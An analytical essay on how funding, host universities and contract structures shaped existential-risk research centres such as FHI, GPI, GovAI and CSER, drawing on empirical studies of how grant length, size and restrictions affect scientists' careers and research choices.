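It can be hard to decide which papers belong to a centre. In 2017 Larks discussed two papers on decision theory by the CSER researcher Yang Liu and noticed that neither named CSER as a funder or as Liu's affiliation. A count based on staff lists would include these papers, which a count based on acknowledgements would leave out.

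Larks stopped writing the reviews after 2021, later recalling that they had become a huge amount of work and that it was never clear how many people they helped. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey, estimates funding and staff for different lines of research. Unlike the Larks reviews, it does not mainly aim to direct donations. Its estimates are useful, but they do not replace a yearly comparison of the centres.

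### What the same people might have written

In the first review, Larks asked whether each paper was "replaceable", meaning that AI researchers with no special concern for safety would have written it anyway. FHI did well on this test because much of its research on AI strategy would probably not have existed without people worried about existential risk.

The test can show that a centre added something to the world, but not how funding affected its work. Perhaps nobody else would have written FHI's papers on errors in insurance models either. To judge what research FHI gave up by taking Amlin's money, one would need to know what Armstrong and Sandberg would have written in those years on an unrestricted grant, and whether FHI could have employed them at all without Amlin. Publication lists don't contain that information. Comparing FHI's papers before and after its large grants would not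 provide it, because by then FHI had also become bigger and more famous, and AI had become a more respectable subject.

Larks was sceptical of the argument that safety researchers should work on mainstream problems, such as self-driving cars or unemployment, to gain credibility for their main concerns. Larks suspected that once AI had solved a narrow problem, people would stop thinking of the solution as AI, and expertise in it would no longer bring much influence over AI policy. Oxford's automation research gives this guess some support, because public interest in jobs led to a separate programme on jobs.

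*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by researchers from FHI, CSER, OpenAI and elsewhere, is harder to judge. It dealt with threats from existing and near-term AI. Larks thought it barely touched on existential risk and that its main benefit was probably to build credibility for later. Ó hÉigeartaigh was pleased with it and said it had greatly influenced the debate. He thought it had introduced ideas, such as when researchers should be less open about their work, that would matter more as AI became more powerful. If so, the report did bring some of the centres' main concerns to a new audience. But Ó hÉigeartaigh was defending his own centre's work, and he gave no example of a reader who had become interested in existential risk because of the report.

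His more specific example, from biology, is a survey of 20 emerging issues in biological engineering, only some of which were risks. CSER researchers helped to produce the survey. They presented it at a 2017 meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and in 2018 to the scientific advisers of the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons. Both audiences were already responsible for preventing some of the disasters that CSER studies. The insurers who read FHI's work for Amlin had no such responsibility, so CSER's mainstream work could help more directly to prevent those disasters.

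A paper can also matter for reasons that have little to do with its readers. Natalie Jones, a Cambridge doctoral student mentored by a CSER researcher, led a paper on how the British government could represent future generations. While Jones and her co-authors were finishing it, CSER helped her and other students set up a parliamentary group on the subject, which was one of the paper's main recommendations. CSER then provided the group's secretariat, administrative work that project grants seldom cover.

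## Closures, spin-outs and continuing centres compared

A centre can fail because its donors stop funding it, or because its university stops it from using their money. FHI had generous donors when Oxford closed it. Oxford's part in the closure is easier to judge when FHI is compared with the Centre for the Governance of AI, which left FHI and Oxford in 2021; the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), which belonged to the same faculty; and the two centres at Cambridge.

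### FHI's last years

FHI was at its largest just before the pandemic. Sandberg remembers about 40 staff, plus interns, summer fellows and visitors, in offices so full that people had to stand at research meetings. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) points out that by then FHI was bigger than the faculty that housed it and employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. In 2019, some of the staff listed things that might destroy the institute. Many of them suggested university administration, and the specific dangers included a hiring freeze.

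The freeze on hiring and fundraising came in 2020. Ough dates the hiring freeze to late that year and says that brief exceptions were occasionally negotiated. FHI's short contracts made the freeze much more damaging. Suppose an institute has 40 people on three-year contracts, about 13 of which end each year. If it extends 30% of those, as Sandberg estimates FHI did, about nine people leave every year. If it cannot hire replacements, it will have about 21 people left after two years, even if nobody resigns early.

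By June 2022 FHI's staff had shrunk to the same number as in 2017, partly because the AI governance team had left. Some people left for other reasons. One researcher who joined in October 2021 later wrote in an online discussion that FHI had offered too little management, support and strategy.

FHI also lost at least one project because of the university's procedures. Jan Kulveit had led a successful effort to forecast the first wave of Covid-19 and wanted to extend it to the whole world before a second wave. A donor offered the money, but the extension never happened. The university would have found the grant too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit wanted to hire software engineers from outside.

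FHI's attempts to improve matters sometimes backfired. It asked Open Philanthropy, its largest donor, to press Oxford's vice-chancellor for more autonomy, and staff told Ough that the university took this badly. Cotton-Barratt's resignation letter, which criticised Bostrom's management, eventually reached the faculty. Bostrom thought the letter had set FHI back administratively by about a year.

In January 2023 Bostrom published and apologised for a racist email he had written in 1996, after learning that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. It also would not discuss FHI's future with them, because that was a matter for the director. In August it told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and accepted his apology as sincere, and he returned to work.

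Meanwhile, senior staff had been looking for a way to save the institute. They discussed appointing a chief executive to manage it while Bostrom directed the research. They also considered joining an Oxford college, moving to the physics faculty or leaving the university. They were reluctant to leave because they valued Oxford's name, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the move to physics.

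According to the closing statement of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. In March 2024, Lewis Hammond, an FHI researcher, learned of the closure when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April.

### Explanations for the closure

Oxford has said little in public about the closure and has not contradicted Bostrom's account of it. The university's statement, reproduced in *The End of the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), called the closure a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers, but gave no reason. Bostrom told Ough that the university had cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI, and that when he asked whether the email had played any part, it said no.

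The timing supports that answer, at least for the start of the trouble. The freeze began about two years before the email became public and before the collapse of FTX damaged effective altruism's reputation. Either scandal might have made Oxford less willing to rescue FHI, but neither can explain the freeze. Covid-19 could more easily explain a stop to hiring, but the Global Priorities Institute, in the same faculty, reported that it had grown continuously since 2018 and had 15 full-time researchers by late 2021.

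Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". The 308 emails needed to release one small grant would have taken about 26 hours at five minutes each. But he also admits that FHI did not invest enough in university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of the university would receive its messages. He adds that as FHI grew, it was slow to replace the informal organisation that had suited a handful of people.

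Ó hÉigeartaigh put more of the blame on FHI. In an online discussion after the closure, he recalled that when he arrived in 2011, his colleagues regarded the faculty's head administrator as a petty tyrant. He began meeting the administrator once a month to talk through FHI's plans. Nearly everything FHI wanted turned out to be possible if it followed a procedure it had been ignoring or told someone who needed to know. The administrator later worked on a public holiday to help a researcher's wife who was stuck at an airport with a visa problem.

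Ó hÉigeartaigh's account reflects well on him, and a colleague who had also dealt with the faculty divided the blame differently but still urged readers to take his view seriously. His account also fits the small complaints that Ough collected. Staff used Gmail when they should have used Outlook, and travelled without risk assessments. FHI once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a guest, so the faculty had to pay the monthly charges. None of these lapses mattered much by itself, but they made extra work for an office that also had to process FHI's contracts.

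Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director of FHI, told Ough that the faculty cared about well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI cared about "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom thought the faculty was used to appointing someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later. Several staff said relations worsened after a new faculty chair took over in 2018. The chair declined to comment, so nearly all the detailed testimony comes from FHI's side.

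Within four months of FHI's closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty and promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. The new lab had different staff and closer ties to classical philosophy, but its creation suggests that the faculty objected less to FHI's subject than to FHI itself.

Poor relations and a shortage of administrators probably made each other worse. A small office struggled with an institute that had outgrown it, and FHI gave the office little reason to make a special effort. Toby Ord, one of FHI's longest-serving researchers, called its closure "over-determined" in a speech to colleagues afterwards, meaning it had more than enough causes.

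### Why more money was not enough

In 2017 and 2018, Open Philanthropy gave FHI unrestricted funding, which had seemed the obvious remedy for FHI's earlier troubles. FHI expanded for a few years, but the university still had to approve its appointments. A reserve fund can pay a researcher's salary during a funding gap only if the university agrees to extend the researcher's contract.

A large part of the 2018 grant remained unspent. Sandberg says this was because the faculty had too few administrators to handle the hiring and later imposed the freezes. The shortage of administrators suggests that FHI would have struggled to spend the money even without a formal freeze.

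The size of the grant supports this. At Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2014 figure of £77,000 per person, the 40 people at FHI at its peak would have cost £3.1 million a year. At its maximum, the grant could have covered that with more than £1 million a year left over, although costs had risen since 2014 and the grant also paid for other things. FHI also had trouble finding suitable candidates, so the faculty may not be solely to blame for the unspent money.

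Rapid growth may have harmed FHI's position. Each new researcher needed a contract, an office and perhaps a visa, and the donor's money may have covered little of the university's extra work. If Open Philanthropy's current 10% cap on overhead had applied to the whole 2018 grant, Oxford would have received at most £1.2 million for shared costs, or £400,000 a year. At the rate Oxford Brookes University uses, shared costs for 30 researchers would be £2.25 million a year. Oxford's costs may differ, but a donor could probably have helped FHI more by paying for faculty administrators as well as researchers.

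This is strong evidence that unrestricted money is not enough, because FHI had the money and still could not keep its staff. It does not show that such money is useless, because in 2012 FHI had a cooperative administrator but lacked money, with almost no reserve.

### Leaving the university

The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its programme on AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions should manage AI. The programme became FHI's largest team. In 2021 it left Oxford as the Centre for the Governance of AI, or GovAI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions, and he thinks it has had great success since. Ough also credits it with helping to shape how society manages AI.

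Of these cases, GovAI comes closest to separating the effect of the host university from the effect of donors. It had worked under FHI's director and in FHI's offices, and it could appeal to the same mission-aligned donors. GovAI left Oxford University and continued, while the part of FHI that stayed shrank and closed. This makes it more likely that the university was FHI's main difficulty after 2020.

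But GovAI was an unusual part of FHI. It was the largest team and had its own leader, and its subject was about to become much more popular with governments and donors. A group studying the natural rate of human extinction might have left at the same time and run out of money within two years. A spin-out also has to raise the full cost of its payroll, offices and legal advice, whereas a university may absorb part of those costs when a donor caps overhead.

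Some of FHI's other researchers also moved to organisations outside the university. By 2025 Ord and Fin Moorhouse were working at Forethought, a nonprofit based in Oxford but not affiliated with the university. Like GovAI, it concentrates on AI. Sandberg joined the Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research in Stockholm, where Ough expects him to be as free to choose his subjects as he was at FHI. The closure did not end these researchers' careers, but it broke up the mix of disciplines that Sandberg considers one of FHI's strengths.

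Ough reports that Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug" on FHI in 2019 or 2020. That would have meant giving up the university's name and perhaps the largest grant in the faculty's history while FHI's research was going well. Bostrom was speaking with hindsight, and few directors would have made that choice in 2019.

### Hiring through an outside charity

A research group can also stay at its university while an outside organisation employs some of its support staff. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American nonprofit, does this for university groups working on existential risk. A donor gives money to BERI, which can then hire a research assistant or programmer, buy equipment or pay for travel on the group's behalf. The money never enters the university's accounts, so the group does not have to wait for the university to release it.

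This arrangement would have suited Kulveit's forecasting project, which needed outside software engineers for a short time and could not wait for a university to process a grant. It can also help during a funding gap, because a charity can offer someone a few months' work without creating a university post. The University of Chicago's Existential Risk Laboratory already uses BERI for part of its summer fellowship.

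Such a charity is less useful for long-term research posts. It cannot make someone a member of the university or renew the contracts of researchers the university already employs, and the university may refuse to let outside employees use its offices or supervise its students. BERI could have bought a computer or hired a programmer for FHI in 2023, but the faculty would still have decided whether Sandberg kept his job.

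Using a second employer can also leave colleagues working under different rules. From 2021 FHI shared a building, Trajan House, with several nonprofits, and university employees, including everyone at FHI, were not allowed to use its nap room. That difference was trivial, but similar differences in pay or job security could cause resentment.

Donors can fund a centre through both its university and an outside charity, as Open Philanthropy did when it funded GPI through Oxford and Effective Ventures. This gives the centre some protection if either organisation becomes slow or unhelpful, but it requires two sets of accounts.

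### GPI's closure

For several years, GPI seemed to prove that a centre could prosper in Oxford's philosophy faculty. It shared Trajan House with FHI and relied heavily on the same donor, Open Philanthropy, yet it kept hiring after FHI could not. Both centres were also subject to the faculty's rules, so the rules and the donor's money cannot by themselves explain the difference.

GPI was younger and smaller than FHI, and much of its work suited a philosophy faculty. It published in leading journals and held named lectures. By its own account, it also ran 20 academic workshops and a programme for economics graduates, who went on to universities such as Stanford, Chicago and MIT. A philosopher with no interest in existential risk could recognise all of this as success. FHI had few such supporters in the faculty, despite its bestselling books and invitations to speak to governments.

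In 2025, Ough's book still described GPI as a survivor of the faculty's bureaucracy, but GPI closed at the end of July that year. GPI's own history gives the date and lists its achievements, but gives no reason for the closure. Vivalt's remark in 2024 that funding had tightened was not about a decision to close. GPI should therefore not be counted as a second centre that Oxford's bureaucracy closed, or as one that closed because its donors withdrew.

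GPI's closure weakens one lesson that people might have drawn from FHI, that a centre can last if it has good relations with its faculty and publishes conventional work. Both may have helped GPI to keep hiring, but it closed after seven years, whereas FHI lasted 19.

### The Cambridge centres

CSER started with stronger academic backing than FHI. Two of its three founders, Rees and Price, were senior Cambridge professors. Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the centre for them, had much less freedom than Bostrom. He later wrote that he was too junior to play Bostrom's role, and that he answered to a board of professors who mostly worked in other fields and often saw things differently. In 2015 he considered resigning, but Bostrom persuaded him to stay.

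That board may have helped CSER survive by giving influential people in the university a stake in it. It also limited how far the centre could follow one person's vision. Survival is an incomplete measure of a centre's success. One critic in the same online discussion thought FHI's refusal to compromise had produced much better research than either Cambridge centre, and considered its 19 years a success. Ó hÉigeartaigh rejected the criticism of Cambridge but agreed that Bostrom had made some brave intellectual choices that he himself might not have made.

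CSER's leadership is now funded for longer than most of its research has been. Matthew Connelly's five-year post as director should run until mid-2028. Ó hÉigeartaigh is also still at Cambridge. According to his online profile, Sean_o_h, he directs a programme on AI strategy, safety and governance, and works with CSER and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. A researcher with ties to several groups may be less exposed when one of them loses a grant.

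A master's course in Global Risk and Resilience gives CSER another possible source of income. If a course had 20 students and the centre received £8,000 of each student's fee, it would bring in £160,000 a year, enough for two researchers at Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2014 costs. Unlike a project grant, this income can continue for as long as students apply. But someone has to teach and examine the students, and the university decides how much of the fees the centre keeps.

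The course could matter more for CSER's position in the university than for its budget. A degree needs teachers every year, so the university has a reason to create permanent academic posts and would find it awkward to let every contract expire. FHI lacked this protection because Bostrom deliberately spared his researchers from teaching. That gave them more time to think, but it also meant that few people outside FHI would miss them.

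The Leverhulme Centre's security has come from a ten-year first grant, long enough for a doctoral student to finish and then hold two three-year research posts. The grant ends in about 2026, when the centre has to replace roughly £1 million a year. That would take two or three grants the size of CSER's second Templeton grant, all at once. A long grant postpones the search for money, and a centre that has used the time to build a reputation and win other funders will be much better placed when it ends.

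### What the comparison can show

| Centre | Host | Main funder | Type of post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHI | Oxford, philosophy faculty | Oxford Martin School, then Open Philanthropy | Fixed-term, usually two or three years | Closed April 2024 |
| GPI | Oxford, philosophy faculty | Open Philanthropy | Many early-career posts without tenure | Closed July 2025 |
| GovAI | Oxford until 2021, then independent | Mission-aligned donors | Outside the university since 2021 | Continued as a nonprofit |
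| CSER | Cambridge | Templeton and a mixture of others | Research posts on grants, five-year directorship | Continuing |
| Leverhulme Centre | Cambridge | Leverhulme Trust | Posts supported by a ten-year grant | Continuing as the grant nears its end |
| Existential Risk Laboratory | University of Chicago | Good Ventures | Mainly short fellowships | Received further funding in 2025 |

Both centres that closed belonged to the same faculty and depended on the same donor, so the table alone cannot show whether the host or the funder posed the greater danger. GovAI and the Chicago laboratory have continued under other hosts with money from mission-aligned donors, which suggests that relying on such donors does not by itself cause a centre to close. But Chicago's programme is small, and GovAI had unusual advantages.

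The Cambridge centres differ from the Oxford ones in too many ways for the comparison to show why some centres survived. They had different funders and a different host university, and CSER had the support of influential professors from the start. The six groups are also not independent cases, because GovAI came out of FHI, CSER took its first executive director from FHI, and CSER's researchers helped to create the Leverhulme Centre.

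The case for blaming Oxford, FHI's host, rests mainly on the order of events: the money arrived, the faculty stopped FHI from hiring, and the staff left while much of the money remained unspent. This is good evidence about FHI, but for the other centres it shows only that donors should check whether a university will let a centre spend a grant before they make one.

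## Surveys and natural experiments on how funding affects scientists

Nobody can say how many researchers FHI would have kept with steadier funding, because there was no second FHI to compare it with. But economists and sociologists have studied how funding affects thousands of other scientists. Many of them work in biomedical laboratories, where junior researchers' jobs depend on the next grant, much as they do at existential-risk centres.

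### Staff losses during a funding gap

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) pays for much of the country's biomedical research through a grant called the R01, which a laboratory must renew every few years. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied what happened to staff when the renewal came more than 30 days late. They linked universities' payment records, which show who worked on each grant, to tax records, which show where those people worked later. Their main sample was about 4,200 people in 600 laboratories that each relied on a single R01.

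To estimate the effect of a funding gap, the researchers compared how outcomes changed in laboratories with and without one. Suppose the share of staff with no job in the United States rises from 4% to 10% in laboratories with a gap, and from 4% to 7% in the others. The gap then accounts for three of the six percentage points, because the other three would probably have occurred without it.

The real effect was also three percentage points, an increase of 40%, which implies that the share of people without jobs rose from about 7.5% to 10.5%. About half of the extra people without jobs seem to have left the United States for good, and they became 90% less likely to publish in a given year. People who kept working in the country earned 20% less than colleagues whose funding had continued. Doctoral students and postdocs suffered most. Professors were largely unaffected, and so were laboratories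 with more than one grant.

The Good Science Project's *The Value of Stability in Scientific Funding* explains that these grants were delayed but eventually renewed, so staff were leaving laboratories that would soon have money again. But the delays were not random. A laboratory with a weaker proposal may wait longer for its renewal, and its staff may already be looking for other jobs. The comparison over time accounts for long-standing differences between laboratories, but not for problems that began just before the funding gap.

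If a funding gap had affected all nine of FHI's researchers in 2013, the three-point estimate implies about a one-in-four chance of losing one extra person. But the estimate counts only people with no American job, so it leaves out a postdoc who moves to a bank or a rival laboratory. Armstrong and Sandberg, whom FHI had to keep on with money from its reserve in 2012, had less protection than an American professor, whose university normally goes on paying at least part of the salary. Even FHI's senior researchers were in a position closer to that of the postdocs in the study.

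Having several grants should protect a centre, as it does a laboratory, if the centre can move people between them. Restricted grants make that difficult, and two projects supplied most of FHI's income. The direction of the result therefore applies well to small centres, but the effect could easily be larger.

### The American cuts of 2025

In January 2025, days after a new administration took office, the White House froze nearly all federal grants and loans. According to the Association of American Universities, the White House later withdrew the order, but other orders led agencies to review and cancel existing grants. The think tank ITIF, in its report *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025), counted 12,588 NIH awards in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade. The number of R01 grants fell by 24%.

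The news outlet STAT surveyed nearly 1,000 NIH-funded researchers and published the results in March 2026. More than a quarter had laid off laboratory staff and over 40% had cancelled planned projects, according to a summary by Almeida (2026), in *Survey*. Granted AI, which also summarised the survey, reports that 81% of junior tenure-track scientists thought the disruption could endanger their chance of a permanent post.

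The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot show how many of these layoffs would have happened in an ordinary year, and researchers who had lost money may have been more likely to respond. It is also too early to know what happened to the people who lost their jobs. Even so, cancelled grants should do more damage than late ones. A postdoc whose laboratory has a short funding gap can apply to another nearby, but in 2025 that one might have been cutting staff too.

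Existential-risk centres could face the same problem on a smaller scale because they share few donors. If one large donor withdrew, several centres might lose money at the same time and be unable to hire one another's staff. The University of Chicago laboratory's known grants come from a private foundation, so the federal cuts should not have reduced them directly. But a university that has lost federal money may be less willing to pay salaries between grants.

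NIH also began to pay a larger share of its grants in full at the start instead of year by year. This gives recipients more security, but fewer projects win grants at first. For example, a funder with $10 million a year can support ten five-year projects at $1 million a year each, starting two each year. If it switches to paying for all five years of new projects in advance, it still owes $8 million in the first year to projects already under way. The remaining $2 million covers less than half of one new $5 million grant. The funder can start two projects a year again only in the fifth year, when it has met its old commitments.

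Granted AI reports estimates that the change could reduce the number of new NIH grants by about 970 in the 2026 financial year. A donor that moved existential-risk centres from yearly awards to long ones would also have to make fewer new awards unless it increased its budget for a few years, so established centres would gain security while new ones waited for funding.

### Whether longer grants make researchers bolder

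The best-known evidence for long and flexible funding concerns the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity that funds selected scientists rather than specific projects. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 of the institute's investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied mainly on grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The institute gave its investigators more money for longer, with fewer conditions, and was lenient in its early reviews.

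The investigators published 39% more papers than one would expect from the comparison group, and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. They also failed more often, publishing 35% more papers that were cited less than their least-cited earlier paper. They were also more likely to change the direction of their research.

This is weaker evidence for the kind of funding Sandberg recommends than it looks, because the institute's support differed from an NIH grant in several ways at once. Myers and Tham (2023) point out in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* that this makes it hard to credit any single feature, such as length. The institute also chooses people it expects to do unusually well, and early prizes may not fully reflect what its selectors saw in them. For a small centre, the increase in failures is the most important finding to remember. A donor who gives researchers more freedom should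 expect some bad papers along with the good ones, and a centre with only a dozen researchers may have several years of failures before a success.

Myers and Tham used a survey to try to isolate the effects of a grant's length and size. They emailed about 132,000 professors at American universities and used 4,175 replies, 40% of them from the humanities and social sciences. The response rate was only 3.3%, though respondents and non-respondents had similar publication and grant records. Each professor imagined receiving a grant of a random size between $100,000 and $2 million and a random length between two and ten years. They then picked, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would allow them to make.

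The changes in the last two columns below follow from Myers and Tham's estimates and are in percentage points.

| Change in research | Professors choosing it | If the grant lasts twice as long | If the grant is twice as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand current projects | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Take more risks | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Explore new directions | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
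| Improve accuracy | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

Only three of these ten effects are clearly distinguishable from chance after adjusting for the number of comparisons: the two reductions in speed, and the increase in current projects when the grant is larger. Funders' changes to grants are usually smaller than a doubling. In 2015, for example, part of NIH introduced a grant that was about 30% longer and 15% smaller than an ordinary R01. Myers and Tham calculate that choosing one grant over the other would change a professor's chance of picking any given strategy by only about one percentage point.

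Doubling the length of the grant increased risk-taking by about seven points more among tenured professors, who have permanent posts and can rarely be dismissed, than among untenured professors. Myers and Tham suggest that untenured professors may face an evaluation so soon that a longer grant makes little difference to them.

Myers and Tham's result suggests that job security and long grants are most effective together. Longer grants might therefore have made FHI's researchers bolder even though they had no tenure, because a longer grant could have extended their jobs too. It would then have worked more like a step towards tenure than it does for an American professor, whose next evaluation comes on the same date whatever the length of the grant. The result carries over to a centre only if the university is willing to let contracts run as long as the funding.

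Older studies cited by Laudel and Glaser (2014) also linked major discoveries and creative work to steady sponsorship, as well as to small groups and autonomy. Those studies started from successful research and looked for what the successes had in common, so they are less useful to a donor who wants to know how many small, stable groups achieved nothing remarkable.

### How much money researchers would give up for time

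Myers and Tham's second experiment asked the professors to choose between two grants from an anonymous donor. The first was shorter, and the survey stated its amount. The professors had to say how much the longer one would have to pay to be equally attractive. Myers and Tham assumed that a grant's value is proportional to

*A*^γ × *D*^(1−γ),

where *A* is the total amount and *D* the number of years. If γ were 1, professors would care only about money, and if it were 0, they would care only about time. The best estimate was 0.77. A professor offered an average grant of $782,000 over three and a half years would thus give up about $57,000 to have it for one more year. By the same formula, $1 million over three years is worth as much as $810,000 over six.

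These preferences seem to contradict Sandberg, who would rather have long funding with fewer restrictions than big funding. However, the professors' average salary was about $157,000, and only $25,000 of it, or 16%, came from grants. When a grant ended, most of them would keep their jobs and most of their pay, whereas an FHI researcher could lose both. People with more at stake would probably give up more money for extra time, so the professors' answers are a poor guide to what a researcher on a fixed-term contract would accept.

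The size of a long grant still matters to a centre. Spread evenly, $1 million over three years is about $333,000 a year, while $810,000 over six years is $135,000. A centre that could employ three researchers on the first grant could afford only one on the second. It would have to decide whether the added job security was worth having two fewer researchers, and the one it employed would have no colleagues to talk to.

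Few funders offer the long, modest grants that would suit a small centre. Among 222,041 grants that American universities received between 2000 and 2012, fewer than 1.5% ran for more than six years and were worth less than $1 million. Existential-risk centres are therefore not unusual among academic research groups in lacking such grants.

### Freedom to choose the subject

Respondents to Myers and Tham's survey could spend each hypothetical grant on any research project. The survey therefore provides considerable evidence about the effects of grant size and length, but none about the effects of restrictions on topic, which Bostrom and Armstrong complained about most.

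The economist Tyler Cowen, the entrepreneur Patrick Collison and the scientist Patrick Hsu set up Fast Grants in 2020 to fund Covid-19 research very quickly. A survey of recipients asked about restrictions as well as the effects of the grants. According to Cowen's summary on his blog Marginal Revolution, *What we learned doing Fast Grants* (2021), 64% of respondents said the work would not have happened without the grant, and another 32% said the grant had accelerated it by a few months.

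Of the 81 recipients who answered, 78% also told the survey they would change their research "a lot" if they could spend their existing funding however they liked. More than half said they spent over a quarter of their working time on grant applications. Professors in Myers and Tham's broader sample reported spending 9% on average, so the burden seems to vary widely between fields or kinds of researcher.

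The 78% figure may overstate how badly restrictions distort research. The respondents had just received quick and flexible money from the people asking the questions, who were arguing for that kind of funding, and "a lot" can mean different things to different scientists. Myers and Tham's results also give some reason for doubt. Offered an extra grant with no restriction on topic, only 33% of professors named new directions among their two main changes, compared with the 40% expected if they had picked two of the five options at random. Most wanted to do more of what they were already doing.

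The two surveys may both be right, because getting an extra grant differs from having the conditions on old grants removed. A scientist might use new money to finish current projects and still resent the terms of the grants that pay for them. Professors have often built their careers on subjects that funders like. FHI recruited people to study existential risk and then had to put some of them on other topics, so the gap between the research they wanted to do and the research they were paid to do was probably wider than it is for a typical professor.

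In *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation*, Franssen, Scholten and colleagues (2018) looked at how researchers spend unrestricted money. They studied eight large awards to four successful Dutch research groups in the humanities, social science, mathematics and geosciences, and interviewed nine to eleven people in each group. Five of the awards were grants that required a project proposal. The other three were Spinoza prizes, which reward past work and let the winner decide what to do next.

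The grants were generous and set no topic, yet the winners used them in much the same way, mostly to hire doctoral students and postdocs to carry out parts of a plan. The proposals contained some risky ideas, but usually in peripheral parts, where failure would not ruin the project. A geoscientist said reviewers always ask how an applicant knows something will work. One of her colleagues said the real breakthrough behind her grant had come earlier, from an accidental finding in data the group was collecting for another purpose.

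The prizewinners spent their money in more varied ways:

- A humanities professor built a network of about 500 experts from 40 countries to write an encyclopedia, with six student assistants to run it.
- A geoscientist wanted her group to learn genetics, but the management would not pay for a post. She offered to cover the first five years of a new researcher's salary if the institute took over afterwards, and it agreed.
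- A mathematician spent about half the prize on hiring another professor, who was a good mathematician but also "really good in running things".

The geoscientist kept some of the prize for small needs, such as €1,200 to let a visiting student stay another month. FHI wanted a reserve fund partly to cover needs like these. The mathematician's choice supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that core staff are worth paying for, even in a field where most people work alone.

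Franssen and colleagues' findings apply to existential-risk centres better than most findings do, because three of the four groups were outside the laboratory sciences or on their border, and one was in the humanities. But three prizes are a very small sample. The winners were among the most successful scholars in the Netherlands, and some of their groups also had large project grants, which may have freed the prize money for other uses. A young centre with the same money might have to spend it on salaries.

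They also interviewed junior staff and found that postdocs were more willing to try something uncertain if they had several years left on their contracts and already had a good publication record. One social scientist with a workshop to prepare said she would "simply go for these safer ideas". This fits the result on tenure in Myers and Tham's survey. It also raises a problem for Sandberg's defence of short contracts, because such contracts may attract adventurous people and then give them a reason to be cautious.

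### The cost of moving scientists to a new topic

If researchers find it hard to change subject, funders should have to offer them a lot of money to do it. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) estimated how much, using 453 NIH calls for proposals on particular diseases, methods or groups of patients from 2006 to 2009. Myers compared each call with what scientists had already published to measure how much further they were willing to move from their usual topics when more money was available.

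Even a large increase in funding would shift scientists' research topics only slightly. According to an abstract of the paper's 2018 version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), it takes a fourfold increase in funds to move a scientist by one standard deviation, "a qualitatively small difference". The standard deviation here measures how much topics typically differ. The increase is about $1 million a year, which implies a starting amount of about $330,000. The published version omits these figures from its abstract but still reports that even small changes of direction require a lot of money.

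Amlin paid FHI only about £300,000 a year, roughly what it cost to employ the four people on the insurance project. At the fourfold ratio, it would have paid about £1.2 million. Amlin may have paid less partly because the project drew on FHI's earlier research on errors in models, so its staff did not have to change topic as much as the project's title suggests. They also had no laboratory to re-equip.

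But the difference in researchers' alternatives is probably more important. A biomedical scientist who dislikes a funding call can ignore it and apply for an ordinary NIH grant on a familiar subject. Some of FHI's researchers might have had no job there in 2013 without Amlin's funding. A funder can get an insecure researcher to change subjects for very little money, so Myers's estimate probably understates how easily funders can steer a small centre with no reserve.

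Chicago's summer fellowship is another rough comparison. Its funder gave more prominence to AI in 2025, and the recorded awards for the fellowship were only about a quarter larger that year than in 2024. If this changed what the students studied, it cost much less than an NIH call would have.

Scientists can also respond to funders without changing what they study. Laudel (2023), in *Researchers' responses to their funding situation*, distinguishes four kinds of response: trying to change the funding available, choosing which money to seek, deciding how to use it, and adapting the content of the research. FHI tried all four. It asked Open Philanthropy to press Oxford for more autonomy, sought industry money that its rivals could not get, pursued its own questions within ENHANCE, and studied insurance. Only the insurance research would be obvious from a list of publications, though the other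 responses also took up staff time.

In earlier interviews for *The art of getting funded*, Laudel (2006) looked more closely at the fourth response among experimental physicists in Australia and Germany whose universities had less and less money for research. The physicists adapted their projects to suit outside funders, which affected the quality and originality of their work. Leading scientists used different strategies from the rest, and the two countries' funding systems also led to different behaviour.

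Laudel extends these findings only to fields that need expensive resources and have come to rely on outside money. Philosophy does not seem to qualify, because a philosopher with a permanent post can write a paper without a grant. But a philosopher at FHI needed a grant to have a post. The salary was the expensive resource, so the pressure to adapt may have been just as strong.

Grimpe found in 2012 that scientists tend to specialise in certain grants and that the different kinds do not complement one another, so winning one kind may not help a researcher win others. This is discouraging for a centre that hopes an insurance contract will impress academic or philanthropic funders, and it is consistent with FHI's work with Amlin, which led to no obvious further income. Scientists may also specialise because they prefer to apply where they already know the procedure. If so, a centre that made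 the effort to approach other funders might do better than the average scientist in the study.

### What competition can improve

Project funding also has advantages. Wang, Lee and Walsh (2018), in *Funding Model and Creativity in Science*, surveyed researchers in Japan and compared projects funded by competitive grants with projects funded from universities' regular budgets. The grant-funded projects were more novel on average, but this advantage was confined to high-status researchers, such as senior and male scientists. Among junior and female researchers, grant-funded projects were less novel.

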